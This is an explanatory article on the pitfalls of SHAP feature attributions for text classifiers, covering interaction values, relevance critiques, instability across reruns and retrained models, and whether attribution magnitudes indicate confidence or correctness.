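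Both classifiers give "not good" the same score, and in both of them "not" has a SHAP value of −2.4 and "good" has 0.6. But deleting "good" raises the log-odds to −0.6 in the first classifier and lowers them to −2.1 in the second. The SHAP value of "good" is therefore a good guide to the effect of deleting the word in the second classifier, but it has the wrong sign for the first.

The classifiers differ in their interaction, which is what two words do together beyond the sum of what each does alone:

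interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

The interaction between the two words is −3.0 in the classifier with negation and 0 in the additive one. It is −1 in the moderation filter that needs only one of the words and +1 in the filter that needs both. SHAP gives half of the interaction to each word. In the classifier with negation, "good" adds 2.1 on its own, and its half of the interaction, −1.5, lowers its SHAP value to 0.6.

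### Reporting the interactions separately

Interaction values keep the shared part apart. In a longer text, the interaction between words i and j can depend on which other words are present, so the usual definition averages it over every group S that contains neither of them, with the weight

|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!

In "not very good", the interaction between "not" and "good" is −3.0 without "very" and −2.7 with it. The weights are equal, so the average is −2.85. If we do the same for the other pairs and subtract each word's half-shares from its SHAP value, we get this:

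| Part of the text | Value |
|---|---|
| not | −0.95 |
| very | 0.25 |
| good | 2.05 |
| not with good | −2.85 |
| very with good | 0.45 |
| not with very | −0.15 |
| **Sum** | **−1.20** |

The sum is the same as before, but the table is much easier to understand than the original SHAP values of −2.45, 0.40 and 0.85. It shows that "good" is strongly positive and that "not" more than cancels it. The table also predicts the effect of deletions far better. The three rows that involve "good" sum to −0.35, so deleting the word should raise the log-odds by 0.35, and it actually raises them by 0.30. The small error comes from an interaction among all three words, which a table of pairs leaves out.

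The main drawback of interaction values is their number. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs. Extending KernelSHAP's regression to include them all would raise the number of coefficients from 100 to 5,050, and determining them without further assumptions would take at least that many runs of the model. A coloured sentence can't display so many values, and interactions among three words would add another 161,700. Interaction values also depend on masking as much as ordinary SHAP values do.

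Four runs of the model are enough to test one particular pair of words. Each run uses the same text except for the pair: one with both words, one without the first, one without the second, and one without either. Comparing the outputs distinguishes a pair in which either word is enough from one in which both are needed.

### Credit for an irrelevant feature

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that SHAP values can be wrong about whether a feature matters at all, even when computed exactly.

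Their definition of relevance comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any member would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

Their example is a function of three yes-or-no features, which we can turn into a spam filter. If an email is a reply, the filter flags it exactly when it contains a link. If it isn't a reply, the filter flags it exactly when it contains the word "prize". For the value function, they average the filter's output over all combinations of the unknown features, treating each combination as equally likely. The base value is then 1/2, and these are the SHAP values for two emails:

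| Email | Flagged? | Being a reply | Link or no link | "Prize" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reply, no link, "prize" | no | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| reply, link, "prize" | yes | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

Being a reply and having no link together guarantee that the filter won't flag the first email. No other minimal set of features does, so "prize" is irrelevant, but its SHAP value is 1/8. In two of the six orders, we learn about "prize" first, and the average output rises from 1/2 to 3/4. In one order, we learn about it when we know only that there is no link, and the average rises from 1/4 to 1/2. In the other three it changes nothing, so the average gain is (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4)/6 = 1/8.

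The second email has two minimal sufficient sets. One is being a reply and having a link, and the other is having a link and containing "prize". All three features are therefore relevant, but being a reply gets a SHAP value of 0.

If the filter also flags any email that contains "urgent" but neither a link nor "prize", an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one. For a reply that contains a link, "prize" and "urgent", the minimal sufficient sets are the same two as before, so "urgent" is irrelevant. Its SHAP value is 1/24, while being a reply, which is relevant, still has a value of 0. Huang and Marques-Silva found such cases by searching through functions of three and four yes-or-no features.

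A follow-up paper, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), proves that a feature is relevant exactly when some minimal set of changes that alters the prediction includes it. For example, someone who wanted the first email flagged could add a link or send it as a new message, and would have no reason to change "prize".

The follow-up also extends the argument to classifiers with several classes, but one of its examples is weak. The classifier has classes numbered 0 to 3 and chooses class 1 whenever its first feature is 1, so no other feature is relevant in those cases. For one such input, the first feature gets a SHAP value of −1/24, and the two irrelevant ones get −1/6 and −7/24. These values come from averaging the class numbers, which treats class 3 as three times class 1. If we instead apply SHAP to whether the output is class 1, which is closer to how people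 use it for classifiers, the first feature gets 1/2 and the others get 0. This objection doesn't apply to the spam filter, which has only two outcomes.

### Guarantees and averages

Relevance concerns what guarantees a prediction, while SHAP values measure what changes the output on average. If we know nothing else about an email, the word "prize" does make a flag more likely, and a value of 1/8 correctly reflects this. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the word affected the decision about this particular reply.

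Relevance is also a poor standard for many text classifiers, because a guarantee has to hold for every possible input. Suppose a linear classifier labels a review positive. Any word with a negative weight could occur often enough to reverse the prediction, so every sufficient set has to include all such words. The relevant features would then include thousands of words that the review doesn't contain.

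The list is shorter if masking is the only change allowed. In "not very good", the classifier predicts "negative" whenever "not" is present, whichever other words we mask, so "not" is the only relevant word. But masking the other words changes the probability of "negative" from 0.71 to between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on which ones we mask. Relevance doesn't reflect these changes in confidence because it depends only on the predicted class.

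The result also depends on the value function. Suppose we give a group of features a payoff of 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise, then apply Shapley's formula. An irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient group sufficient, so it gets 0 by the null-player property. A relevant feature does so at least once, so its value is positive. In the first email, being a reply and having no link now get 1/2 each, and "prize" gets 0. In the second, the link gets 2/3 and the other two features get 1/6 each. Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva take this general approach in *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024). They attribute the misleading scores to the value function and propose several replacements for it, but keep Shapley's formula.

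The sufficiency game's values are never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the prediction. They may also be too slow to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that for one class of logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values are fast to compute but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist. Any score that is zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones would settle that question, so computing it is at least as hard. They suggest instead listing all the minimal sufficient sets and ranking features by how often they occur, with more weight for smaller sets, but the number of sets can grow exponentially.

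### What attributions cannot reveal about other texts

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a broader result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It covers every attribution method that is linear and complete (meaning it satisfies the efficiency property), including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. If the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich class, such as neural networks, no way of using the attributions alone to predict its response to a changed feature is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

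A SHAP value computed by masking a word doesn't show how the prediction would change if another word replaced it. For example, two classifiers could both give the one-word review "good" log-odds of 2 and a mask token log-odds of 0, so "good" would have a SHAP value of 2 in both. If the first classifier gives "decent" log-odds of 1.8 and the second gives it −3, replacing "good" with "decent" would barely change the first classifier's output but would reverse the second's prediction. The SHAP values are the same because neither calculation uses the output for "decent".

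The theorem is about the worst case. It doesn't show that attributions are uninformative for the models people actually train, many of which respond similarly to similar words. It does mean that the properties of Shapley values can't by themselves justify a conclusion about edits. (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, summarise the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.)

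### Running the same explanation twice

Two people who explain the same prediction can also get different SHAP values. One possible reason is sampling error, which arises because the software used only some groups of words or some reference data. More computation would bring the two results together. The other possible reason is ambiguity, meaning that the two people used different value functions or different models. In that case, more computation would make each result more precise but wouldn't remove the difference between them.

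In "not very good", the contribution of "good" ranges from −0.9 to 2.4 depending on the order in which the words are added, with an average of 0.85, while "very" averages 0.40. If the software estimates these averages from ten random orders, the standard error of the gap between them is about 0.42, almost as large as the gap itself, and roughly one run in seven will rank "very" above "good". With 100 orders, the standard error falls to 0.13 and this will almost never happen. In an additive classifier, each word contributes the same amount in every order, so a single order would be enough. The interactions that SHAP values conceal therefore also make those values hard to estimate by sampling orders.

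Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the effect on tables of data about people, not on text. They kept the trained model and the input fixed and ran the explanation five times, each time filling in absent features from a new random sample of 100 training examples. The five runs gave ten pairs per prediction. The figures below are for KernelSHAP explanations of a neural network.

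| Dataset | Run pairs with different leading features | Cases where the five runs did not all agree |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 67.7% |

For two thirds of borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious payment problems, the most important feature changed between runs. On the other two datasets it usually stayed the same. Even where the rankings changed a lot, the importance values changed little. Many features had similar values, so a small shift could reorder them.

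The paper opens with an extreme case, a German Credit applicant whose top three features in one run were all different from those in another, although the model was 94% confident that the applicant was a bad risk. For the median applicant, the same three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions (probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6) than for confident ones (above 0.9 or below 0.1). But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the confident predictions had less stable explanations for several types of model. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the SHAP values for these predictions were small and close together. A confident prediction can therefore still have an unreliable ranking of features.

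Much of this is sampling error. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49% of run pairs with 100 background examples and in 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, which has only eight features, Hwang and colleagues could use every group of features and all 313 training examples, and the disagreement disappeared. On German Credit, they used all the training examples but at most 1,024 of the 65,536 groups, and 9 to 13% of run pairs still disagreed for the neural networks.

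Agreement between runs can also be misleading. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random sample with 100 representative points chosen by a clustering method. The explanations hardly varied from run to run, but for Give Me Some Credit their top three features differed from those based on the full training data in 78 to 90% of comparisons. The representative points define a different value function, so the software was consistently estimating a different set of Shapley values.

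The SHAP library's estimates can be poor even for small models. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its feature rankings with exact ones for 3,200 inputs to small logical classifiers, and the order matched completely for only 113. Some of the mismatches may involve features with almost equal values.

Token masking needs no background sample, so the sampling error comes from the choice of word groups. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same predictions of neural text classifiers and measured how much the top-ranked features overlapped. The top-ranked features varied less when they were sentences than when they were tokens. This makes sense because a review of ten sentences has only 1,024 possible groups, while one of 200 tokens has about 10⁶⁰. But a value for a whole sentence doesn't show which of its words mattered.

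The library's Partition explainer avoids this kind of variation, since it follows a fixed tree instead of drawing random groups.

### Retraining the model

Training a model again can change its SHAP values much more than rerunning the explanation does. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can have three properties at once when training can produce models that rank two features in opposite orders. They define the properties as follows:

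- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with SHAP values adding up to the output.)

Because "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together, one training run might put most of the weight on "Hong" and another on "Kong". A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say "Hong" above "Kong". If the ranking is also stable, it puts "Hong" first for both models, so it isn't faithful to the second, which gives "Kong" more weight.

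The whole proof is that one fixed order can't match two different orders. Caraker and colleagues verified it in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It would be more useful to know how often equally good models disagree.

Researchers trained 20 XGBoost models, a popular type of decision-tree ensemble, on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features appeared in reverse order in more than 10% of the models. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour cells with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places about 48% of the time.

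The order of two correlated features is unstable only if the features are also similarly important. In data on loans from Lending Club, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order never became unstable. Some of the variation in the breast cancer results came from evaluating the models on different test cases. When Caraker and colleagues used the same test cases throughout, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

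Caraker and colleagues ran a further experiment on the breast cancer data that separates sampling error from disagreement between models. They explained one neural network 20 times with KernelSHAP, using different background samples, and then explained 20 networks trained from different starting weights.

| What varied | Unstable pairs, out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Background sample of 50 examples | 47 (11%) |
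| Background sample of 200 examples | 18 (4%) |
| The trained network | 380 (87%) |

Quadrupling the background sample removed more than half of the sampling error. It could not reduce the figure in the last row, because the networks actually use the features differently.

### Averaging over several models

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of 25 or more models and reporting features as tied when the average can't separate them. For the two correlated measurements in the breast cancer data, averages over 25 models still gave different orders 30% of the time, and averages over 50 models never did. The second result is probably automatic, since they had only 50 models to draw from and every average over 50 would use the same ones.

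Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, propose a similar remedy. They retrain the model on random resamples of the data and score each feature by

(1 − P₀) × m² / s

where P₀ is the share of models in which the feature gets no credit, m is its median total attribution magnitude in the other models, and s is the standard deviation. Their motivating example uses gene measurements from cancer patients. Three random splits of the data all produced models with perfect test scores, but the three top-ranked genes were different each time. In a simulation with 10 informative features and 990 useless ones, SHAP values from a single model put only four of the informative features in the top 12, and the strongest of them got a value of zero. Combining ten models put eight in the top 12.

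Averaging SHAP values across models is a good way to find out which features are informative, but it doesn't correct an error in SHAP. If a model didn't use the strongest feature, zero is the right value for that feature. Someone who wants to know why a deployed classifier flagged a comment needs the SHAP values of that classifier, because an average over 25 others could credit words that it ignores.

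### Retrained text classifiers

For text, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, using the TF-IDF values of up to 1,000 words. The top-ranked word was unstable in 60% of documents, and the top three were unstable in 91%. Correlation between words can't account for much of this, because only two pairs of words changed order in more than 10% of comparisons, the worst being "eternal" and "hell". More likely, the leading words in a document often have similar SHAP values, so a slightly different model can reorder them. The overall rankings of words were still very similar, with an average correlation of 0.905 between models.

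Neural text classifiers have the same problem. Zafar and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in their initial random weights. Even when such networks make the same predictions, their top-ranked tokens can differ. Here too, sentence rankings agreed better than token rankings.

Caraker and colleagues also trained five copies of DistilBERT to classify film reviews, and 14.5% of adjacent token pairs had an unstable order. Training for three times as long didn't change that figure. But they ranked the tokens by attention weights, so the result isn't direct evidence about SHAP.

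### Models of different types

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared logistic regression with four kinds of decision-tree ensemble on 24 datasets, using only cases where all five models predicted the same class. The models' average accuracy was broadly similar, ranging from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for XGBoost. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. On CNAE-9, a text dataset with 856 word features, the share was above 60%.

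The explanations of two tree models had an average correlation of 0.676, compared with 0.415 for those of a tree model and logistic regression. On an income dataset, XGBoost's explanations consistently emphasised marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's emphasised education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could therefore reach different conclusions about two models that made the same predictions.

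Two models always get the same SHAP values if they give the same score to every masked input, as the network and the lookup table do for "not very good". The models in this study agreed only on the predicted class of the original inputs. One could be 51% confident and the other 99%, and their scores for the masked versions could be completely different. Their SHAP values can therefore differ, and each explanation can still be correct for its own model.

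The study may also overstate the effect of the model's type. It explained the tree models with TreeSHAP, an exact method for decision trees, and logistic regression with KernelSHAP, using 1,000 samples. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from sampling error or from differences in how absent features were treated.

In an experiment where all models were trained on the same data, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. Thackshanaramana takes this as proof that the type of model causes the difference. But Caraker and colleagues report that the seed doesn't affect XGBoost unless it trains on random subsets of the data or features. The first comparison was therefore probably between two copies of the same model.

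A later experiment in the same paper included neural networks and gives a more moderate picture:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

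Changing the type of model increases disagreement, but two neural networks disagree almost as often as a linear model and a tree model do.

Thackshanaramana suggests computing the average correlation between several models' SHAP rankings for each case before reporting an explanation. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, but when the average was below 0.5, it agreed only 34.1% of the time. A low average is a good reason not to present one model's top-ranked word as a fact about the text, though that word may still correctly identify what influenced that model.

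## Whether larger SHAP values mean a more confident classifier

Two classifiers can both label a review negative, one with 51% confidence and the other with 99%. Larger SHAP values may not show which is more confident, because a model can be unsure when it has found strong signs of two classes at once. People who see only the coloured words in a SHAP explanation often take large values to mean that the model is sure, and conclude that it is probably right. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) explicitly makes the first of these assumptions. The paper's reasoning is that a model that isn't highly confident has found no strong sign of any class, so its tokens won't have high scores for any class.

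### Confidence, calibration and correctness

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. With two classes, the decision boundary is where both have a probability of 0.5, which means log-odds of 0. The distance from the boundary is |L|, the absolute value of the log-odds, and it fixes the confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−|L|))

Log-odds of 3 and −3 both give a confidence of 95%, but for opposite classes. With more than two classes, researchers often use the margin instead, which is the highest probability minus the second highest.

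This distance is measured in the model's output, so it doesn't show how many words someone would have to change. Suppose an additive classifier has a base value of 0 and gives two reviews log-odds of 3. One review has a single word worth 3, and the other has three words worth 1 each. Masking one of those words lowers the confidence to 50% for the first review but only to 88% for the second.

A prediction is correct if it matches the true label. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and correctness over many predictions. In the standard account by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should get about 80 of them right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between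 confidence and accuracy, giving each bin a weight proportional to its size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × | accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m |

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through an example with nine predictions of "cat", "dog" or "toad". Sorted into bins of width 0.2, they give these figures:

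| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The ECE is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.2)/9 = 0.104. With bins half as wide, the same nine predictions give an ECE of about 0.18.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't imply high accuracy. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats. A model that always predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of 0 but is right only 70% of the time.

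Accuracy can also stay much the same while calibration gets worse. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a network to answer questions such as which department should handle a customer's message. With 143 training examples, it reached 74.3% accuracy and an ECE of 6.7%. Training it longer on the same examples raised accuracy by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant, but raised the ECE to 20.6%.

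### From large values to a reliable answer

Written out in full, the popular argument goes like this:

1. The SHAP values sum to the model's output minus the base value.
2. So larger SHAP values mean that the output has moved further from the base value.
3. So the model is more confident.
4. So its answer is more reliable.

The starting point is just the efficiency property, which is true. But efficiency is about the sum of the signed values, and the argument then moves on to their size. Here are four texts for which a two-class classifier's SHAP values are in log-odds:

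| Base value | SHAP values | Sum of magnitudes | Output | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4, −4 | 8.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | +1, +1, +1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| −2.2 | +2.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 55% |
| −2.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −3.0 | 95% (other class) |

The first text has by far the largest values, but they cancel out and leave the prediction uncertain, as might happen with a review that calls the acting superb and the script dreadful. The second text has small values that all push the prediction in the same direction.

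The last two texts contain no cancellation. In the third, the output moves a long way from the base value, but most of that movement only brings it back to the boundary. In the fourth, the base value is already well on the negative side, so a small shift in that direction is enough for high confidence. An output further from the base value means a more confident classifier only if the base value lies on the boundary or the output moves away from the boundary.

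Base values far from zero are common. The two film reviews in the SHAP library's documentation had base values of −0.72 and −2.18 with the same classifier. If the SHAP values for each review's words summed to 2.2, the classifier would classify the first review as positive with 81% confidence, and the second would be almost exactly on the boundary between positive and negative.

A single large SHAP value is also an unreliable sign of confidence, because other values can offset it. In "i didnt feel humiliated", "humiliated" had a value of 6.54 and the network gave sadness a probability of 99.6%, but that probability depends on the other values being small. If "didnt" had a value of −6 instead of −0.09, the total would be −0.28 and the probability of sadness would be 43%, while "humiliated" would keep the same value and the same shade of red.

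With more than two classes, even a larger sum of SHAP values can go with lower confidence. Many explanations, including those in the framework of *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, divide up the raw score that a network gives to one class. The softmax then converts all the classes' scores into probabilities, so the probability of one class depends on the other scores too. If three classes have scores of 5, 5 and 0, the first has a probability of 50%. If the scores are 2, −2 and −2, it has a probability of 96%. Assuming a base score of 0, the SHAP values for the first class would sum to 5 in the first case and 2 in the second. Explaining the log-odds of the class avoids this problem, because they take the other classes into account.

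### When confidence is a guide to correctness

We can read a classifier's confidence directly from its output, without SHAP values, but how well it indicates the answer's reliability depends on calibration. Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but much worse calibrated, with confidence usually above accuracy. They suggest this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), networks remain significantly miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence, and *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) describes the same tendency in language models that classify texts. But when Khan and Misri put wrong labels into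 the training data, their network's average confidence fell below its accuracy.

Overconfidence also inflates SHAP values. Suppose a classifier often gives log-odds of 4 or −4, which is a confidence of 98%, but gets only 88% of those predictions right. A standard fix, which Guo and colleagues call temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number chosen on held-out data. Dividing by 2 gives log-odds of 2 or −2 and a confidence of 88%, which matches the accuracy. By the linearity property, this also halves the base value and every SHAP value, but the predictions and the ranking of the words stay the same. A model with larger SHAP values than another may therefore just be worse calibrated.

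Even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong in one of every twenty predictions it makes with 95% confidence, so its confidence can't establish whether a particular prediction is correct. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) calibrated its classifiers by temperature scaling before looking for confident mistakes, so that poor calibration wouldn't explain them. The SHAP calculation also never uses the correct label. If an annotator changed a review's label from "positive" to "negative", the prediction would go from right to wrong, but every SHAP value would stay the same. Attribution patterns may still be statistically associated with errors, and some researchers train a second model to look for such patterns.

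### What the magnitudes do tell us

The signed sum fixes the output exactly, but the magnitudes give only a limit. Let A be the sum of the magnitudes, |φ₁| + … + |φₙ|. A sum can't be larger in magnitude than the sum of its parts' magnitudes, so

|f(x) − φ₀| ≤ A

The output can differ from the base value by at most the sum of the absolute SHAP values. If that sum is small, the output must be close to the base value, but if it is large, the output could be either far from the base value or very close to it.

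How much the limit overstates the distance depends on the cancellation. Call the sum of the positive values P and the combined size of the negative ones N. Then the distance from the base value is |P − N|, while

A = P + N = |P − N| + 2 × (the smaller of P and N)

For "not very good", P is 0.40 + 0.85 = 1.25 and N is 2.45. The magnitudes sum to 3.70, but the output moves by only 1.20. The difference of 2.50 is twice P. The magnitudes sum to more than those for the text with three values of +1, but the classifier is only 71% confident about the review. Readers can work out the output from P, N and the base value, but not if P and N are reported only as a sum.

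For a two-class model explained in log-odds, the limit on the output also limits the confidence. The output's distance from the decision boundary is at most |φ₀| + A and, if A is smaller than |φ₀|, at least |φ₀| − A. If the base value φ₀ is 0 and the SHAP magnitudes sum to A = 0.4, the confidence can't exceed 60%, so small values do imply low confidence here, as people often argue. But if the base value is −2.2 and the magnitudes sum to 0.8, the output must be between −3.0 and −1.4. The classifier therefore predicts the negative class with between 80% and 95% confidence, even though the SHAP values are small.

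A confidence of 95% requires log-odds of 2.94 in either direction, which sets a minimum for the total magnitude of the SHAP values. If the base value is 0, the magnitudes must sum to at least 2.94. If it is −2.2, a total of 0.74 can be enough for a negative prediction, but a positive one needs at least 5.14. High confidence in a rare class therefore requires large SHAP values if the base value is far on the other side. However, large values don't guarantee high confidence, because they can cancel out.

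If a classifier's base value is near the decision boundary and most texts contain evidence for only one class, SHAP values of larger magnitude go with higher confidence. This may be why magnitude so often seems to be a good guide to confidence in practice. It fails as a guide for mixed reviews, sarcastic comments and other texts with evidence on both sides, and people are most likely to want to know how confident the prediction is for these texts.

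### Averages per word

Studies often report the average magnitude per word instead of the sum, so the result depends on the length of the text. All the texts below have a base value of 0.

| SHAP values | Words | Average magnitude | Sum of magnitudes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of +1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 73% |
| three of +1 | 3 | 1.0 | 3 | 95% |
| three of +1, the rest 0 | 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 95% |
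| thirty of +0.1 | 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 95% |
| fifteen of +0.1, fifteen of −0.1 | 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 50% |

Adding 27 words that the classifier ignores to a three-word text cuts the average magnitude of the SHAP values to a tenth without affecting the prediction. The classifier's confidence can also differ greatly between texts with the same average. Suppose each word has a value of 0.2 or −0.2, with the sign decided by a coin toss, so that the average magnitude is always 0.2. The output typically differs from the base value by about 1 for a text of 25 words and by about 4 for a text of 400, because such a sum grows with the square root of the number of words. With a base value of 0, the confidence is about 73% for the short text and 98% for the long one.

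Using the sum instead of the average doesn't solve the problem, since the sum grows with length too. It would be 5 for the shorter text and 80 for the longer one. Sampling error makes this worse, because errors in opposite directions cancel in a signed sum but accumulate once we take absolute values. If 200 tokens make no difference to the model, and the software estimates each value with a standard error of 0.05, the magnitudes will still sum to about 8.

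The size of the units has a similar effect. When software adds up the values of the tokens in a word, values with opposite signs cancel, so the sum of the magnitudes falls or stays the same. In the film review where a passage of 82 tokens had a single value of 1.306 (an average of 0.016 per token), dividing the passage further could only have increased the sum of the magnitudes or left it unchanged. Anyone comparing magnitudes between texts would have to check that the software divided the texts equally finely.

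### Two detectors of biased news

*Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how the size of SHAP values relates to whether a prediction is correct. It compares two neural networks, bias-detector and DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT, that label sentences from news articles as biased or unbiased. The second is a version of RoBERTa with extra pretraining for this kind of text. The study tests both on BABE, a dataset of sentences labelled by experts.

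Ghosh used SHAP to explain the probability of "biased", so the values are in units of probability, not log-odds. For each model, Ghosh planned to explain up to 100 true positives (biased sentences that the model flagged), 100 false positives (unbiased sentences that it flagged) and 100 true negatives (unbiased sentences that it didn't flag). There weren't enough false positives, so the totals were 237 sentences for bias-detector and 212 for the other model. Ghosh left out biased sentences that the models missed.

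| | bias-detector | DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| Share of flagged sentences that were biased | 92.4% | 97.0% |
| Share of biased sentences flagged | 80.1% | 70.5% |
| False positives explained | 37 | 12 |
| Their average SHAP magnitude | 0.0354 | 0.0215 |
| Their average probability of "biased" | 0.796 | 0.673 |

For bias-detector, the false positives had the highest average SHAP magnitude of the three groups, higher than the true positives. For DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT, the true positives had a higher average than the false positives. Ghosh concludes that bias-detector has "stronger internal evidence" for its false alarms than for its correct detections, and that the other model's explanations fit its performance better.

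If the pattern for bias-detector is real, it is a clear counterexample to the idea that larger SHAP values mean a more reliable answer. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one dataset and only 37 false positives, and the paper doesn't report a significance test for the difference in magnitude. The average for the true positives appears only in a chart. If individual sentences' averages had a standard deviation of 0.015, the difference between the means for 37 false positives and 100 true positives would have a standard error of about 0.003, so a gap of less than 0.006 could easily be chance. With only 12 false positives, as for the second model, the standard error would be about 0.005.

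The paper reports one significance test, which compares how often each model is wrong when the other is right (p = 0.017). Ghosh takes this as support for a difference in false positive rates, but the test covers all types of error. The published scores imply that bias-detector made 148 errors on 1,000 test sentences and DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT made 177. Bias-detector therefore made significantly fewer errors overall, even though it had more false positives.

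The paper's false positive rates, 15.6% and 5.7%, are shares of the explained sentences (37 of 237 and 12 of 212), but a false positive rate is normally the share of unbiased sentences that a model flags as biased. The scores imply 441 unbiased sentences, so the actual rates are about 8.4% and 2.7%. DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT still has many fewer false positives, though the reduction is 68% by this count, not the 63% the paper reports.

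Calling the magnitudes "evidence" for the prediction is also a problem, because an average of absolute values combines evidence for and against it. Among the words with the largest values in bias-detector's false positives, "illegal" counted towards bias (0.140), but "said" (0.130), "tuesday" (0.113) and "could" (0.109) counted against it. The false positives may have high magnitudes partly because they contain a lot of evidence against bias, in which case the evidence was mixed rather than strong. Reporting the positive and negative values separately would have shown whether this was so.

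Ghosh finds it puzzling that the model confidently flags these sentences when so many of the top words count against bias, and suggests that word-level SHAP values miss interactions or context. These values do hide interactions, but the total can be explained without them, because the base value and the remaining words must make up the difference.

Sentence length could also affect the average. If the SHAP magnitudes in a sentence sum to 0.885, the average per word is 0.0354 for 25 words and 0.0295 for 30. The paper doesn't compare sentence lengths across the three groups, so the same pattern could appear if the false positives were slightly shorter.

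The model with larger SHAP magnitudes in its false positives was also more confident about them, as the popular argument would predict. But this compares only two averages from two different models, and calibration could explain the difference. A better test would use the data already collected to check whether, within each model, sentences with larger magnitudes also had higher confidence, after controlling for sentence length.

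### Predicting confidence from attributions

Atanasova and colleagues tested whether explanations predict confidence, using differences between class scores rather than magnitudes. They trained three kinds of neural network, including BERT, on film reviews, tweets and e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. For each token, they subtracted its scores for the other classes from its score for the predicted class, then summed these differences over the text. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the network's confidence from the result.

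One of the explanation methods was Shapley value sampling, the estimate from random orders of words. These are its average errors for BERT, on a scale where confidence runs from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Shapley sampling | Random scores | Shapley sampling, balanced | Random scores, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.158 | 0.276 |
| Film reviews | 0.071 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.160 |
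| Tweets | 0.073 | 0.092 | 0.169 | 0.260 |

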